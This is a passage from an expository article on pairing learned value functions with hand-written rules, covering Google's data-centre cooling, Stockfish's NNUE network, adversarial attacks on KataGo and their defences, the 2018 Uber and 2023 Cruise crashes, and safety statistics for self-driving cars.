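Google had earlier used a similar system in its own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system was moving from recommending actions to controlling the cooling directly. According to Cooling Post, neural networks predict energy use for different actions every five minutes, and the program picks the best action that meets its safety constraints. The local control system checks the action before carrying it out.

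MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* gives Google's figures for the improvement, 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cites a 40% reduction in cooling energy, but that figure comes from the earlier recommendation system.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues describe its algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's. Either way, the Google system combined learned predictions of future energy use with limits set by hand.

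### Stockfish adds a network and then drops its old rules

Game engines are easier to measure because they can play tens of thousands of games under identical conditions. Stockfish, a chess program, searches many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated these scores with a hand-written formula based on chess concepts. The developers then added a small neural network called NNUE, trained on the scores Stockfish gave millions of positions after a moderately deep search.

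Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the formula, both using the same search program. In 60,000 fast games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the available points, equivalent to a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo points.

Later that month the developers combined the network with the hand-written formula. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the hybrid used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the formula otherwise, which made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 Elo points. The formula was less accurate than the network but faster, and a rough score is enough when one side is a queen ahead. The program improved because the saved time allowed a deeper search, not because the formula corrected the network's mistakes.

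By 2023 the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to text from Stockfish's documentation posted on Lichess. The developers removed it that year. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the formula made up about a quarter of the code, and that removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. These losses are larger than the margins of error of about one point, so the formula still helped slightly, but the developers decided that the gain no longer justified the work of maintaining it.

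The program still uses other hand-written rules, including alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect its choice. If one move keeps the game level and another allows a reply that wins a rook, the program can reject the second move without examining the other replies. It also searches less deeply after moves that look unpromising. A patch in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023) scales the network's score by the number of pawns, using some constants that an automatic tuning program had set.

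Elo differences measure only average results against the opponents tested. A program can gain hundreds of points and still have a weakness that those opponents never exploit.

### A rule that stopped one attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has such a weakness. Like AlphaZero, it combines search with a learned value function that estimates its chance of winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it.

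A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

The researchers then added a hand-written action filter that kept KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule had little effect on normal play, because the filtered program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used search.

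When the researchers repeated the attack on the filtered program, they found a different weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the filtered version and 97.3% against the original, so the passing rule had not caused the weakness. One of the researchers learned the method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

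The ring attack depends on a large error in KataGo's value estimates. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. A deeper search helps, but even with ten million search steps per move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Search corrects a value error only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

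It is also harder to write a rule against this attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts the passing weakness, which the researchers could fix by hand, with the ring weakness. Passing is a single action that a program can easily recognise. A rule to block the ring attack would have to detect whether a large group of stones is in danger, which is what the learned value function gets wrong.

### Later defences in Go

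KataGo's developers began some training games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won only about 6% of games against KataGo playing without search, but its win rate recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, the attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table includes the earlier results for comparison. The rows do not rank the defences, because the number of search steps varies and more steps make the defender stronger.

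| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing rule | Ring | 4,096 | 96% |
| Training positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
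| Nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves, but this did not ensure that the network used the rule correctly.

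The defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the nine-round defender used 4,096 search steps. But the attacker had used less than 5% of the computing power spent on training the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing power, while none of their defences withstood new attacks. The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that its training now uses transformers. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect that this change alone will remove the ring weakness.

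The win rates come from attackers that search for a controller's weaknesses. Conditions on roads and in cooling plants are not chosen to exploit those weaknesses, so the win rates are not failure rates for physical systems.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the events from the car's data.

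| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before emergency braking |
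| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Several hand-written design choices contributed to the accident. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them.

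The one-second delay was meant to prevent emergency braking after false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. When the delay ended, another rule prevented full braking because braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

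Removing the delay alone would not have been enough. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact, the impact speed would still have been 30 to 35 miles per hour under that limit, and a little over 20 under the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

The Volvo also had an emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the two systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

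Uber later changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that both systems could run together. It also removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45, so the result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

The Uber crash is not a clear test of combining a learned value function with rules. Perception software commonly uses trained networks, but the investigation's main technical findings concern how the system handled classifications and braking. Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The operator was meant to take over if the software failed, but both failed at the same time, and the independent braking system was off.

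Uber's earlier driving provided very little evidence about how the software would handle a pedestrian at night. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car.

### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and applied a rule to pull over, so the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

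Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, because a stationary car can cause another collision. In this case, the Cruise car pulled over because its software had misclassified what happened, much as a braking rule can rely on a wrong assumption about the road. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases. Always staying still would also be dangerous, for example if a car stopped on a railway crossing.

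The recall established that the software misclassified the collision, but not whether a learned component was responsible, so the case, like the Uber crash, cannot show how well rules correct learned values. It does show why company accounts need outside checks, because Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

### Learned driving systems in 2025 and 2026

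Manufacturers now describe hybrid control systems in cars on sale. In January 2026 Nvidia said its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines a learned driving system with a conventional safety system running in parallel. This statement describes the design but does not measure how many collisions the safety system prevents or causes.

In 2025, Waymo's own researchers reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads, so it does not isolate the effect of the hand-written rules or of the learned parts.

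The US averages roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Developers will probably update the software many times over that distance, so the result would cover a series of different controllers.
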